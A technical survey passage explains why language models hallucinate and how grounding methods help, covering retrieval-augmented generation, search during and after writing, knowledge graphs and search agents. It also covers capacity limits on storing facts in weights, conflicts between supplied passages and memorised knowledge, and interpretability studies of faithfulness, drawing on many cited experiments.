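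An experiment gives better evidence that errors cause later errors. Chakrabarti compared each model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model, and made tokens less likely if their two probabilities differed by an unusual amount. Doing this after the first error cut later unsupported claims by 35 to 74%.

### Can reasoning models recover?

In the running-total test, reasoning before each answer removed the problem for Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when all of their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to those answers.

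Models do much worse when the error is in the reasoning they are currently writing. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed the sentences that announced the answer from correct solutions to competition mathematics problems. They gave a model the remaining text as its first reasoning step, either unchanged or with the answer altered by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They then added the word "Alternatively" to invite the model to try another approach. Altering the answer cut the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 94.8% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-8B from 71.4% to 37.0%.

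Models can recognise reasoning as unhelpful and still follow it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed models reasoning that solved a completely different question. The larger models almost always recognised it as unhelpful when asked. But when the researchers placed the same text at the start of a model's own reasoning, accuracy dropped sharply. In 28 of the 30 failures they read from the largest model, it had carried on with the wrong question. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most when the planted reasoning was wrong or answered a slightly different question, but even then accuracy reached at most about half its normal level.

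Reasoning models still seem to recover more often than ordinary chat models. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that they recovered from 40.8% of detected failures on a set of mathematics problems, while chat models recovered from 17.8%, but chat models did better on a test of logical reading. For ordinary conversation, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models that went wrong did not recover.

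These results are compatible if a model recovers well when it works out each answer afresh but poorly when it continues reasoning that has already gone wrong. That would be a reason to supply facts before the model starts writing rather than correct its draft later, though none of these studies compared the two. The experiments that planted errors in a model's reasoning used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues could not run theirs on the leading commercial models because the companies do not give users access to the reasoning.

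### Seeded writing without a search

Many systems that supply facts begin with a search, but a person or a program can also choose the facts directly. An early example is Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations that Emily Dinan and colleagues at Facebook released in 2018. In each conversation, one person played a curious learner and the other played a "wizard" who could read Wikipedia passages and picked a sentence to base each reply on. Models trained on these conversations learned to play the wizard. In one test, the researchers gave the model the sentence that the human wizard had picked, so it only had to turn that fact into a natural reply.

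Josifoski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation*, used supplied facts to create training data. They wanted to train small models to list the facts in a text in the format of Wikidata, a public database. This requires many texts paired with complete lists of their facts, which are slow and expensive to produce by hand. The large models of the time could not list the facts directly, so the researchers reversed the task. A program chose a few connected facts from Wikidata, and then a GPT-3.5 model wrote a short text that was supposed to state all of those facts and no others.

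They then took 50 sets of facts and listed the facts stated in the resulting texts. With the better of two models, about 15% of the facts in the texts were not in the chosen set, and about 22% of the chosen facts were missing. So even with a handful of facts and a clear instruction, the model often failed both of Lee's conditions for grounding. The other model, which wrote nearly all of the 1.8 million training examples, did worse, with 43% added and 30% missing.

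This was still a large improvement on the existing dataset, which had used rough automatic rules to match facts to texts and whose lists were missing over 70% of the facts in its texts. Small models trained on the new data beat earlier models of the same size by 57 points on a standard accuracy score. But the test texts also came from a GPT-3.5 model, which probably favoured models trained on similar text.

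### Asking for grounding without supplying facts

A much simpler approach is to tell the model to rely on a source without including the source in the prompt. In *"According to …"*, Weller and colleagues (2023) added instructions such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions. They measured how many of the 25-character strings in each answer appeared verbatim in Wikipedia.

The instructions made the models quote more from Wikipedia. The best instruction raised their overlap with it by 5 to 105% across several models, while telling ChatGPT to use Reddit instead lowered that overlap. But the answers were hardly more accurate. On a set of real Google searches, the best instruction raised ChatGPT's overlap from 32.8% to 37.0% and its accuracy from 32.9% to 33.9%. On trivia questions, its accuracy fell slightly, from 77.8% to 76.6%. The best systems that retrieved documents scored 60.4%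 and 89.4% on the same two sets, although they also differed from ChatGPT in other ways.

In the formula, an instruction like this adds words to the context but no facts. It can make the model more likely to reproduce what it has memorised from Wikipedia, which may help if the right answer is in the weights but hard to recall, but it cannot supply a birthday the model never learned. The overlap score does not measure truth, because a sentence can copy most of its wording from Wikipedia and still give the wrong year. Readers also get no passage to check the answer against.

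### Do seed facts narrow the output?

Seed knowledge can make output less varied. Some of this narrowing is intended, since a user who supplies Solberg's birthplace wants to rule out Oslo. The loss of variety becomes a problem when someone needs many different texts, such as for training data.

The variety then depends largely on how people choose the facts. Josifoski and colleagues programmed their system to favour facts it had rarely used. In the older dataset, the median type of fact appeared 34 times and the rarest only once. In the new one, the median type appeared 1,380 times and the rarest 65 times. The new dataset was larger than most, but it was also better balanced, since its most common type appeared less often than in the older one.

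In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) had GPT-3.5 write claims or questions about supplied passages and compared them with ones people had written for eight datasets. The model's text was less repetitive than people's in five of the eight. It also drew on more varied parts of each passage, while people tended to focus on the beginning, but it copied more of the passage's wording.

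Models trained only on this generated data did worse than models trained on the same amount of human data. Replacing up to 90% of the human examples usually lowered performance only a little, but replacing the last 10% lowered it much more, and adding as few as 125 human examples to a purely generated set reliably helped. Counting duplicates evidently misses something that matters for training. Ashok and May did not test a model that wrote without passages, so their results do not show whether the passages themselves made its output more or less varied.

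### Errors in the seed facts

A more serious objection is that a model will also build on seed facts that are wrong. *PHRBench* (2026) measured this with 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Each question came with either true background information or a version that contained one deliberate error. Across 18 models, the errors lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell the most, from 61.6% to 44.7%.

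Of the kinds of error tested, misstating a condition of the problem did the most harm, while outdated scientific theories did almost none. A model that trusted a misstated condition may have correctly solved the altered problem, so some of the loss may reflect faithful use of false information. The models seldom challenged the errors. For 11 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of responses both corrected the error and reached the right answer.

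Errors can also become harder to spot as a model builds on them. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a test in which four AI agents worked in sequence on financial reports, each using the previous agent's output. The researchers planted 346 false facts at the first stage, then asked GPT-4o to find the errors. It caught 72.0% at that stage but only 50.9% in the final text, where a wrong figure might have become part of a calculation and then of a written conclusion. Overall, 23.7% of the planted errors reached the final text undetected.

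The same checking tools worked much better between stages than at the end, and reduced the share of surviving errors by 42 percentage points. A check right after the first stage caught 75% of the errors, when they were still plain figures that a program could compare with reference values.

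## How external knowledge is found and delivered to the model

Someone who wants a biography of one chemist can paste the facts into the prompt, but a chatbot that takes questions on any subject needs a program to find the relevant facts. The usual design searches a collection of documents once, before the model writes. Other designs search while the model is writing, after it finishes a draft, or each time the model outputs a search request. These designs suit different causes of hallucination, and all of them take time or computing power.

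### From a document to an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and built a system that answers questions from Wikipedia. Most later systems work in much the same way, and some add reranking and citations.

1. A program splits the documents into passages, which *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) calls chunking. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.
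2. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers). Passages with similar meanings should get similar vectors. The program stores them all in an index.
3. When a question arrives, another encoder turns it into a vector too. The program scores a passage by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Approximate methods find the highest scores without going through all 21 million passages.
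4. A reranker may then reorder the best candidates. It reads the question and a passage together, which is slower than comparing two ready-made vectors but usually more accurate. Lewis and colleagues got leading results without one.
5. The program puts the best few passages in the model's context, next to the question.
6. The model writes its answer. If the program has numbered the passages and asked for citations, the model can add a number after each statement.

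BM25, an older method that many systems still use, scores passages by counting the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. When Lewis and colleagues used it in place of vectors, accuracy on a set of real Google searches fell from 44% to 32%. But BM25 did slightly better than vectors at finding evidence for or against short claims, perhaps because those claims tend to name particular people and places.

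A developer can update a retrieval-based system by replacing its index. Lewis and colleagues tested this, without retraining the model, on 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with a 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the year did not match, it got 12% or fewer right.

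### The formula and a small example

Lewis and colleagues calculate the probability of an answer y to a question x by adding up over the retrieved passages, z:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The first factor, p(z | x), is the passage's weight, which is proportional to eˢ, where s is the passage's score. The second is the probability that the model gives the answer with that passage in its context, which is the usual product of next-token probabilities.

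Suppose someone asks where Marta Solberg, an imaginary chemist, was born, and the search returns three passages. The numbers are invented, and the weights are scaled to add up to one.

| Passage | Score | Weight | Probability of "Tromsø" | Probability of "Oslo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography that gives her birthplace as Tromsø | 3 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Article about her laboratory in Oslo | 2 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
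| List of Norwegian chemists | 1 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

The probability of "Tromsø" is 0.67 × 0.95 + 0.24 × 0.10 + 0.09 × 0.03, or about 66%. The probability of "Oslo" is about 19%. If the biography and the list swapped scores, "Tromsø" would fall to 13% and "Oslo" would rise to 41%, even though the search still found the right passage.

Lewis and colleagues tried one version in which a single passage has to account for the whole answer, and another that sums over the passages at every token, so that different parts of an answer can draw on different passages. They gave the second version the word "Hemingway" and had it write a quiz clue. One retrieved passage named *A Farewell to Arms* and another named *The Sun Also Rises*. The
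second passage had most of the weight when the model wrote "Sun", but the passage weights evened out after the first token of each title. The same kind of model without retrieval could complete the title from "The Sun" alone. So the passage seems to have prompted the model to mention the book, and the model's parameters seem to have supplied the rest of the title.

Developers of current chatbots generally skip the sum and put all the chosen passages in the context together. This lets the model combine facts from several passages, and it works even if the developer has no access to the model's weights.

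A single search before writing works best when the needed facts are rare, or are missing or out of date in the model's weights. It also adds little overhead, just one search and a longer prompt.

### Retrieval inside the network

Retrieval can also be part of the model itself. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) mentions REALM, an earlier system that used retrieval during pretraining. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, which does this on a far larger scale.

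RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it searches a database of 2 trillion tokens for similar chunks and fetches each one along with the 64 tokens that originally followed it. It passes the retrieved text through a small encoder rather than adding it to the prompt. Extra layers in the main network then combine the encoder's vectors with the model's own as it predicts the next chunk. The model predicts the first chunk without retrieved text, because there is no earlier chunk to search with.

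Borgeaud and colleagues designed RETRO to give a model more memory without making it much bigger. On the Pile, a large collection of text, RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 despite having 25 times fewer parameters. Retrieval should help most with facts that a small model has no room to store. But the test measured how well RETRO predicted text, and they found that some of its advantage came from copying the retrieved chunks, so the result does not show that RETRO makes fewer false statements.

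This approach requires a huge database and a network built to use it, so a developer must either train a model from scratch or add the new layers to an existing model and train those. Performance improved as more text was retrieved, up to 40 chunks per search, and then began to decline.

### Searching when the model is unsure

A single search at the start can miss facts that become relevant only later. If someone asks where the director of a film was born, the search may return a page about the film that names the director but does not give a birthplace.

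DRAD, a method from Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Entity-Level Hallucination in Large Language Models*, searches when the model seems unsure of a name, place or other specific item. They contrast "Bill Clinton was born and raised in", where a model should be confident of "Arkansas", with "Alice's childhood neighbor now lives in", where many places are about equally likely. DRAD treats an item as a likely hallucination if its tokens have low probability or if the model spread its probability over many alternatives. It then does the following:

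1. cuts off the text just before the doubtful item;
2. searches with the words around the item, leaving out the item itself;
3. puts the three best passages in the context and has the model continue from the cut.

Su and colleagues compared several rules for when to search, using a GPT-3.5 model and questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles.

| When the system searches | Searches per question | Exactly right |
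|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 22% |
| Once, before writing | 1 | 26% |
| After every sentence | 9.6 | 38% |
| When any token is improbable | 5.3 | 24% |
| When a name or other item is doubtful (DRAD) | 1.4 | 39% |

DRAD performed as well as searching after every sentence, with about a seventh of the searches. The rule that searches when the model generates an improbable token would probably do better in ordinary use, because its inventors let it revise a sentence repeatedly and this test allowed only one revision. On a set of yes/no questions, DRAD reached 76% accuracy. Searching after every sentence gave 62%, slightly worse than the 64% without any search, and irrelevant passages may have distracted the model.

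DRAD relies on the model's uncertainty to detect hallucinations, so it can catch gaps in knowledge but will often miss a myth that the model learned in training and repeats with high confidence. It also needs the probability of each token, which some companies do not provide to outside developers, and each search interrupts text generation.

### Searching from an outline

Longer texts require facts that the request does not mention. Godbole, Monath and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Analysis of Plan-based Retrieval for Grounded Text Generation*. When Falcon 180B, an open model, wrote a biography of the author Lorrie Moore, it got the titles of her books right but invented her birthplace and one of her universities. The researchers suspect that models invent details when a text requires facts that are in neither the weights nor the context.

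One approach is to work out which facts a text will need before writing it. The system searches for the subject's name, and the model uses the results to outline the paragraphs. The model then writes questions for each paragraph, the system searches for answers, and the model writes the text from everything the searches found.

One test used 52 news events from after the model's training data ended. With a single search, 67% of the texts were fully supported, which meant an automatic checker found a source for every sentence. Doubling the number of search results lowered this to 63%, but searching from an outline raised it to 87%. When the model wrote its search questions without an outline, the figure was 69%. The benefit therefore seems to come from better-targeted searches rather than from reading more results.

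Another version put each question in the context with a short answer, or with an instruction to skip the question if the search had found no answer. This instruction worked better than leaving the question out (83% of texts fully supported, compared with 77%), perhaps because without it the model tended to cover the missing point anyway.

These figures measure faithfulness to the sources, not truth. The method also takes three model calls instead of one, plus the extra searches.

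### Checking a draft

Even with the right passage in its context, a model may add something the passage does not contain. *Check Your Facts and Try Again* (Peng, Galley and colleagues, 2023) presents LLM-Augmenter, a system that checks a model's draft for such faithfulness errors. In one example, a user asks which footballer joined the Los Angeles Galaxy in 2013 from a team with 12 international titles. ChatGPT names Jaime Penedo and his former club, but a checking program reports that there is no information about the number of titles. The system adds this comment to the prompt, asks for another draft, and repeats the process until a draft passes.

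In a test on customer-service questions, the model received a stock message that its response did not match the sources and that it should try again. This raised a score for word overlap with the sources from 34.1 to 37.4. Having ChatGPT criticise its own drafts worked about equally well (37.1). Overlap is a rough measure, since a model can improve its score by copying more of the source's wording.

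The main drawback is delay, because the system often has to query the model twice for one reply. Peng and colleagues suggest showing users the first draft straight away and offering them the corrected version when it is ready.

### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "Marta Solberg – born in – Tromsø" and "Tromsø – located in – Norway". A program can find the subject of a question in the graph, follow the links and add the facts it reaches to the model's context. This helps with questions whose answers are spread over several documents, where a model might otherwise guess a missing step. But somebody has to build and update the graph, and many important details in a document, such as reasons and exceptions, are hard to express as links.

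LLM-Augmenter builds a small graph for each question. It connects the names in the retrieved text to their Wikipedia descriptions, removes what looks irrelevant and joins the rest into chains of evidence. Peng and colleagues tested this on questions about Wikipedia text and tables, and 87% of the questions needed two or more steps. With ordinary passages, ChatGPT's responses contained on average 4% of the words in the correct answer. The figure was 15% with the chains and 34% with both chains and feedback. The system that built the chains also reranked the evidence, so the improvement may not come entirely from the links. Its top five pieces of evidence included the answer only about half the time.

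### Agents that search repeatedly

In all these designs, the developer decides when the system searches or sets a rule for it, whereas an agent lets the model decide. *ITER* (2026) traces this approach to WebGPT and two later systems, ReAct and IRCoT, which made searching one of the actions a model can take while it works on a problem. The model can search, examine the results and search again.

To find Solberg's birthplace, for example, an agent might search for her name, find her doctoral thesis, see which university awarded it and then search that university's records. Few people could have written the last query at the start, before they knew the university. Agents therefore suit questions where each search depends on what the previous one found.

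Systems that search many sources and write a report are now common. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit among them, and finds that such agents increasingly follow the same cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and writing up. The agent in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) is a simple example. It can send up to three queries at a time, and it alternates between searching and reasoning until it has an answer or runs out of permitted steps.

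Agents usually require the most computing, because they call the model many times and their context grows with every page they read. An early misreading can also misdirect later searches. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) examines whether the gains from search and other tools justify the computing they require, and the answer will differ between a trivia question and a legal brief. Search engines can also be a weak point because, as *ITER* points out, many of them learned to match self-contained questions, while an agent's query depends on what it has already found.

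An agent also has to detect when it needs to search. *Lomekwi* (2026) gave models arithmetic problems and a set of tools, and told them that exactly one tool could solve each problem. A 9-billion-parameter model used no tools in 80 of 180 attempts, apparently because it was overconfident. A 27-billion-parameter model was the best at solving the problems without tools, yet it tried tools an average of 5.6 times per problem. Looking up facts is a different task, but an overconfident model could skip a search in the same way.

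### Can the weights hold all the facts?

Models may need to search for facts because they cannot store every fact in their weights. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves that storage in the weights has a limit and that recall through a tool, such as a database, does not have the same limit. The paper treats a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany".

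Suppose a model has P parameters of b bits each and must know one attribute, with v possible values, for each of n people. Then

P ≥ n × log₂(v) / b

The parameters can have at most 2^(bP) different settings, and each setting gives one complete set of answers. There are vⁿ possible sets of facts, so a type of model that could learn any of them needs at least vⁿ settings. Taking logarithms gives the bound bP ≥ n log₂ v. If there are several attributes, the bits needed for each are added.

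A birthday has 365 possible values, so storing one takes about 8.5 bits, and storing the birthdays of 8 billion people takes about 68 billion bits. Houliston and colleagues cite measurements showing that language models store around 2 bits per parameter, so a model would need about 34 billion parameters to hold them all.

Many models are larger than that. At the same rate, the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek V4 Pro could hold about 380 billion birthdays if they held nothing else, so a shortage of space is unlikely to be the main reason a leading model gets a stranger's birthday wrong. The singleton argument of Kalai and colleagues is a better explanation. This capacity limit matters more for small models and for very large collections of records.

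Houliston and colleagues describe a network that recalls facts through a tool, using at most eight transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up a language model. It identifies which attribute the question asks about, copies the person's name into a database query and copies the result into its answer. Its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people or possible values, so adding people to the database would not require a larger network.

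Both results rest on strong assumptions. The limit on storing facts in weights applies to perfect recall when every combination of facts is possible. Real facts follow patterns, and in one experiment models needed fewer parameters when members of a family shared a birthplace, address and occupation. The result for tools assumes a complete and correct database, and questions that follow fixed templates and fit in the context. It proves that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. The facts also still take up space in the database.

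Experiments with very small models fitted the theory fairly well. Models that memorised needed about eight more parameters for each additional fact. Models that learned to query a database stopped needing more parameters at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, they tended to memorise their own database and did badly on new ones. The team also fine-tuned existing models with up to 8 billion parameters. Memorising new facts damaged their general language ability, especially in the smaller models. Learning to use the database left that ability almost unchanged and took fewer than 20 training steps. After training, answering from the weights was more efficient because it needed no query. The team later renamed the paper *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, which describes the finding more precisely.

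*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues that a model's chance of guessing a piece of information falls exponentially as the information becomes more unpredictable. This applies to facts the model never learned, however large the model is. For example, a model that guesses ten unknown birthdays has about a 1 in 4 × 10²⁵ chance of getting them all right, while a database could return each of them in a single query.

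### Can a model look everything up?

In slides for a talk on the 2025 paper *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Odonnat (2026) concludes that it is "Better to learn to use tools than to memorize facts." One reply is that no model can look up every statement it makes, so it must still rely on parametric knowledge.

A system can search repeatedly while it generates text. Each RETRO search takes about 10 milliseconds, so a 1,000-token answer would need 15 searches, taking about 0.15 seconds in total. But those searches only find similar text. To verify a statement, a system has to write a query, read the results and compare them with the statement. Checking a biography with ten facts could easily require ten or more extra model calls.

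Retrieval can replace only some of the knowledge in a model's weights, because the model needs parametric knowledge to choose a query and make sense of the result. A chatbot has to recognise that "Where is she from?" may be asking for a birthplace and that "Tromsø-born chemist" supplies one. The eight-block network can copy a birthplace without knowing what a birthplace is, but only because every question follows a template.

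A practical system therefore has to choose what to look up based on what the model is likely to have learned already. Peng and colleagues let ChatGPT decide when to use outside information for customer-service questions, and it did so for 24% of them. This worked better than never searching but worse than always searching. DRAD, by contrast, averaged about one search for every two of the Google questions and still did better than a system that searched once for each. This is probably because ChatGPT was unlikely to have learned the customer reviews and company FAQs in the first test, while many of the Google questions were about facts on Wikipedia, which a language model may well have learned.

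A model can be confidently wrong, so some lookups should happen whether or not it is uncertain. Peng and colleagues suggest that a customer service system search the product database whenever a question names a product. A hospital could similarly require a lookup for drug doses and let the model rely on its weights for the grammar of the reply.

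## Why models misstate sources they have been given

A hospital chatbot that looks up every drug dose can still give the wrong one, because the model may misreport the page it finds, even when that page gives the correct dose. Sometimes the model relies on what it learned in training instead. It may also add details that no source contains, or cite a document that does not support its claim.

### When a passage contradicts the weights

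Researchers usually test for reliance on parametric knowledge with altered passages, like the one that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues automated this in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). Their program took a question and a passage that answered it, and replaced the answer (a name, date or number) throughout the passage. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but when asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

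They kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions for which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share for which it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The ratio excludes the 30 other answers, although they are failures too.

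The team fine-tuned its main model, T5, on real Google searches. The model's ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. Much of the memorized information it relied on therefore came from fine-tuning. On the training questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Clumsy substitutions may explain some of the failures, since human readers picked out the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

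More recent models are much more likely to follow a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five of them on 450 trivia questions, many about films and books. Each "document" was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence.

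| Model | Document shown with the question | Document shown after the model had answered | Model told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The last column comes from a separate test on 100 of the questions. When Jeripity Venkata instead told the models to use only the document, all five followed it essentially every time.

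That last result is hard to reconcile with *Task Matters*, in which Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) also told models to answer only from the passage. Passages that contradicted a model's own answer still lowered its score substantially. For each model, they selected questions on which it consistently endorsed one answer and rejected the alternative. They then supplied a passage that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. One implausible passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with passages it agreed with. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, fell from 87% to 42%. The models could evidently find the answer in the passage, because contradictions made little difference when they only had to copy out the sentence that contained it.

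The two studies used different models, but the choice of questions probably matters more. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the trivia questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 only 40%, so for many questions the models had no correct answer to set against the false sentence. A false claim about who directed a film is also much more plausible than one about dance parties on Phobos. The results of Sun, Bai and Dredze are the better guide when a document contains a claim that is implausible given the model's training data, even if the claim is a true but surprising discovery.

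### What decides which side wins

Well-known facts are harder to override. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one on 95% of the trivia questions in the most obscure third and 71% of those in the best-known third. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the same pattern more generally, with models relying on their weights for famous facts and deferring to the context when their confidence is low.

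Some models, but not all, answer from memory more often when the subject is frequently mentioned. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Seventeen of the models clearly answered from memory more often when the country was a frequently mentioned one. Frequency made no difference in Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, possibly because a model trained on enough text stores even rare facts firmly.

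Larger models generally relied more on what they had learned in training than smaller ones did, although model families varied widely. Some small models appeared to follow the source only because they had not learned a competing answer. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, so they had no remembered author to give instead of the false one in the source.

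How the passage is written also matters. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare false statement with a fluent paragraph of about 120 tokens elaborating on it, all 31 models followed the falsehood more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. The wording of the question could matter even more. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with openings such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is" shifted reliance on memory by up to 95 points. A developer who tests a chatbot with only one phrasing may therefore badly misjudge how it will treat documents in use.

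Facts that change or are disputed seem to be especially hard to override. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance better than its popularity did. This is unfortunate because people often supply documents to update such facts. Jeripity Venkata used the number of edits to a Wikidata entry as the measure and found no such effect, but the questions in that study were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film.

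### Making a model follow the passage

Training a model on passages that conflict with its memory can greatly reduce its reliance on that memory. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to T5's training data, enlarging it by about a quarter, the memorization ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. With unaltered passages, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on questions with new answers, and from 21.4% to 25.8% on a separate set of news questions. It fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the questions T5 had trained on, where memorized answers had presumably been helping. But in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), 2 to 15% of the reliance on memory remained even after the researchers had altered every passage the model received.

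A developer who cannot retrain a model can change the prompt. When Sun, Bai and Dredze added an explanation of why the passage's answer was right, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on plausible contradictions rose from 70% to 86%. Repeating the passage worked about as well or better across the models. But when the researchers told Qwen2.5-14B to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, adding the explanation lowered its accuracy from 26% to 4%. Anything that makes a model rely more on its context also makes it easier to mislead with a false passage.

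Other methods change how the system chooses its words. The system can generate one answer with the passage and one without it, compare them, and favour the one the passage supports. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that these methods are slow and tend to give too much weight to fluent text.

### Copying and recalling inside the network

Each layer of a typical language model has two main parts. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, which is how the model reads a passage. Feed-forward networks process each token separately and seem to store much of what the model learned in training. Both parts add their output to a running sum, called the residual stream, which the model uses to compute the probabilities for the next token.

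In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) used this structure to investigate whether models give unfaithful answers because they use the supplied text too little or rely too much on what they learned in training. They studied Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries in which people had marked the hallucinations, and defined two scores.

- **External context score.** For each attention head, take the 10% of passage tokens that it attends to most, average their vectors in the last layer, and measure how similar the result is to the vector of the token the model is writing. A high score suggests that the model is using what the head read.
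- **Parametric knowledge score.** Convert the residual stream into next-word probabilities just before and just after a feed-forward network, and measure how much they differ.

Suppose a passage gives a chemist's birthplace as Tromsø. If the residual stream decodes to "Tromsø" before a late feed-forward network and to "Oslo" after it, that network gets a high parametric knowledge score.

Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher context score in faithful responses than in hallucinated ones. The heads most linked to hallucination were often copying heads, which specialise in copying tokens from earlier text. The feed-forward networks in later layers also changed the next-token probabilities more in hallucinated responses. When the model hallucinated, it had usually attended to the right part of the passage but then lost the information while generating the response.

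These are correlations, so Sun, Zang and colleagues also intervened. They added noise to the copying heads and amplified the late feed-forward networks. The model then assigned faithful responses a much lower probability than when they did the same to other heads and networks. This is good evidence that both parts affect faithfulness, at least in this model.

The scores are less impressive for detecting hallucinations. Detectors are commonly measured by the chance that a random hallucinated response gets a worse score than a random faithful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On RAGTruth, ReDeEP reached 0.75 to 0.82 with three Llama models, while the best rival methods reached 0.71 to 0.81.

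In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) objected that nobody had shown that ReDeEP's scores measure the use of passages and stored knowledge. They measure passage use more directly, by replacing the supplied documents with random ones and seeing how much the model's next-token probabilities change. To measure the use of stored knowledge, they track how late in the network the model settles on its next token. They then tested four predictions that should hold if the measures work, such as that summarising uses the supplied documents more than answering questions does. All four held in four models. As a detector, LUMINA scored above 0.9 on another collection, HalluRAG.

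Later work supports parts of this account. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) also found that later layers increasingly emphasise parametric knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues found that models do not decisively favour either the memorised capital or the supplied one until the second half of the network.

But less recall does not always mean fewer errors. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) examined a Llama model at the moment it writes a citation number, and found that feed-forward networks contributed more to correct citations than to false ones. Dassen and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge can corroborate what the model has read. Their result does not directly contradict ReDeEP, which averaged over whole responses and measured the contribution differently.

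AARF, the remedy that accompanies ReDeEP, strengthens the copying heads and weakens the late feed-forward networks whenever a token's hallucination score is too high. GPT-4o compared responses in pairs and judged those written with AARF to be more truthful overall. The evaluation gives no hallucination rate, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Fouilhé and colleagues cite work in which heads that favoured the context began to favour memory after a slight change in the conflict between the two. A fixed list of heads to strengthen may therefore fail on new kinds of text.

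### Additions in summaries and long answers

A model can also add claims that are not in the passage it was given, even when nothing contradicts that passage. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (Stolfo, 2024) looked for such additions in answers of more than one sentence. For two of the three sets of questions, the models received the documents needed to answer. A program then compared every sentence of the answers with the supplied documents and with the five most similar documents in the model's pretraining data, or in a close substitute for that data.

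Many sentences had no support in either place, even in answers that contained the correct facts. On one set of questions, nearly half the sentences in such answers from Pythia 12B were unsupported, compared with about a quarter for Falcon 180B, the largest model. The unsupported sentences often put a correct name into a false or nonsensical statement, so a test that checks only for the right name would count the answer as correct.

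These models are old, and the search of the pretraining data must have missed some support. The checker agreed with human annotators in 82 of 100 cases. Stolfo also found that models with instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of following instructions, wrote less unsupported text. So did Pythia 12B with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step and favours the most probable overall. When Stolfo counted only answers with enough supported sentences, accuracy under random sampling dropped quickly as the requirement rose, while accuracy under beam search barely changed.

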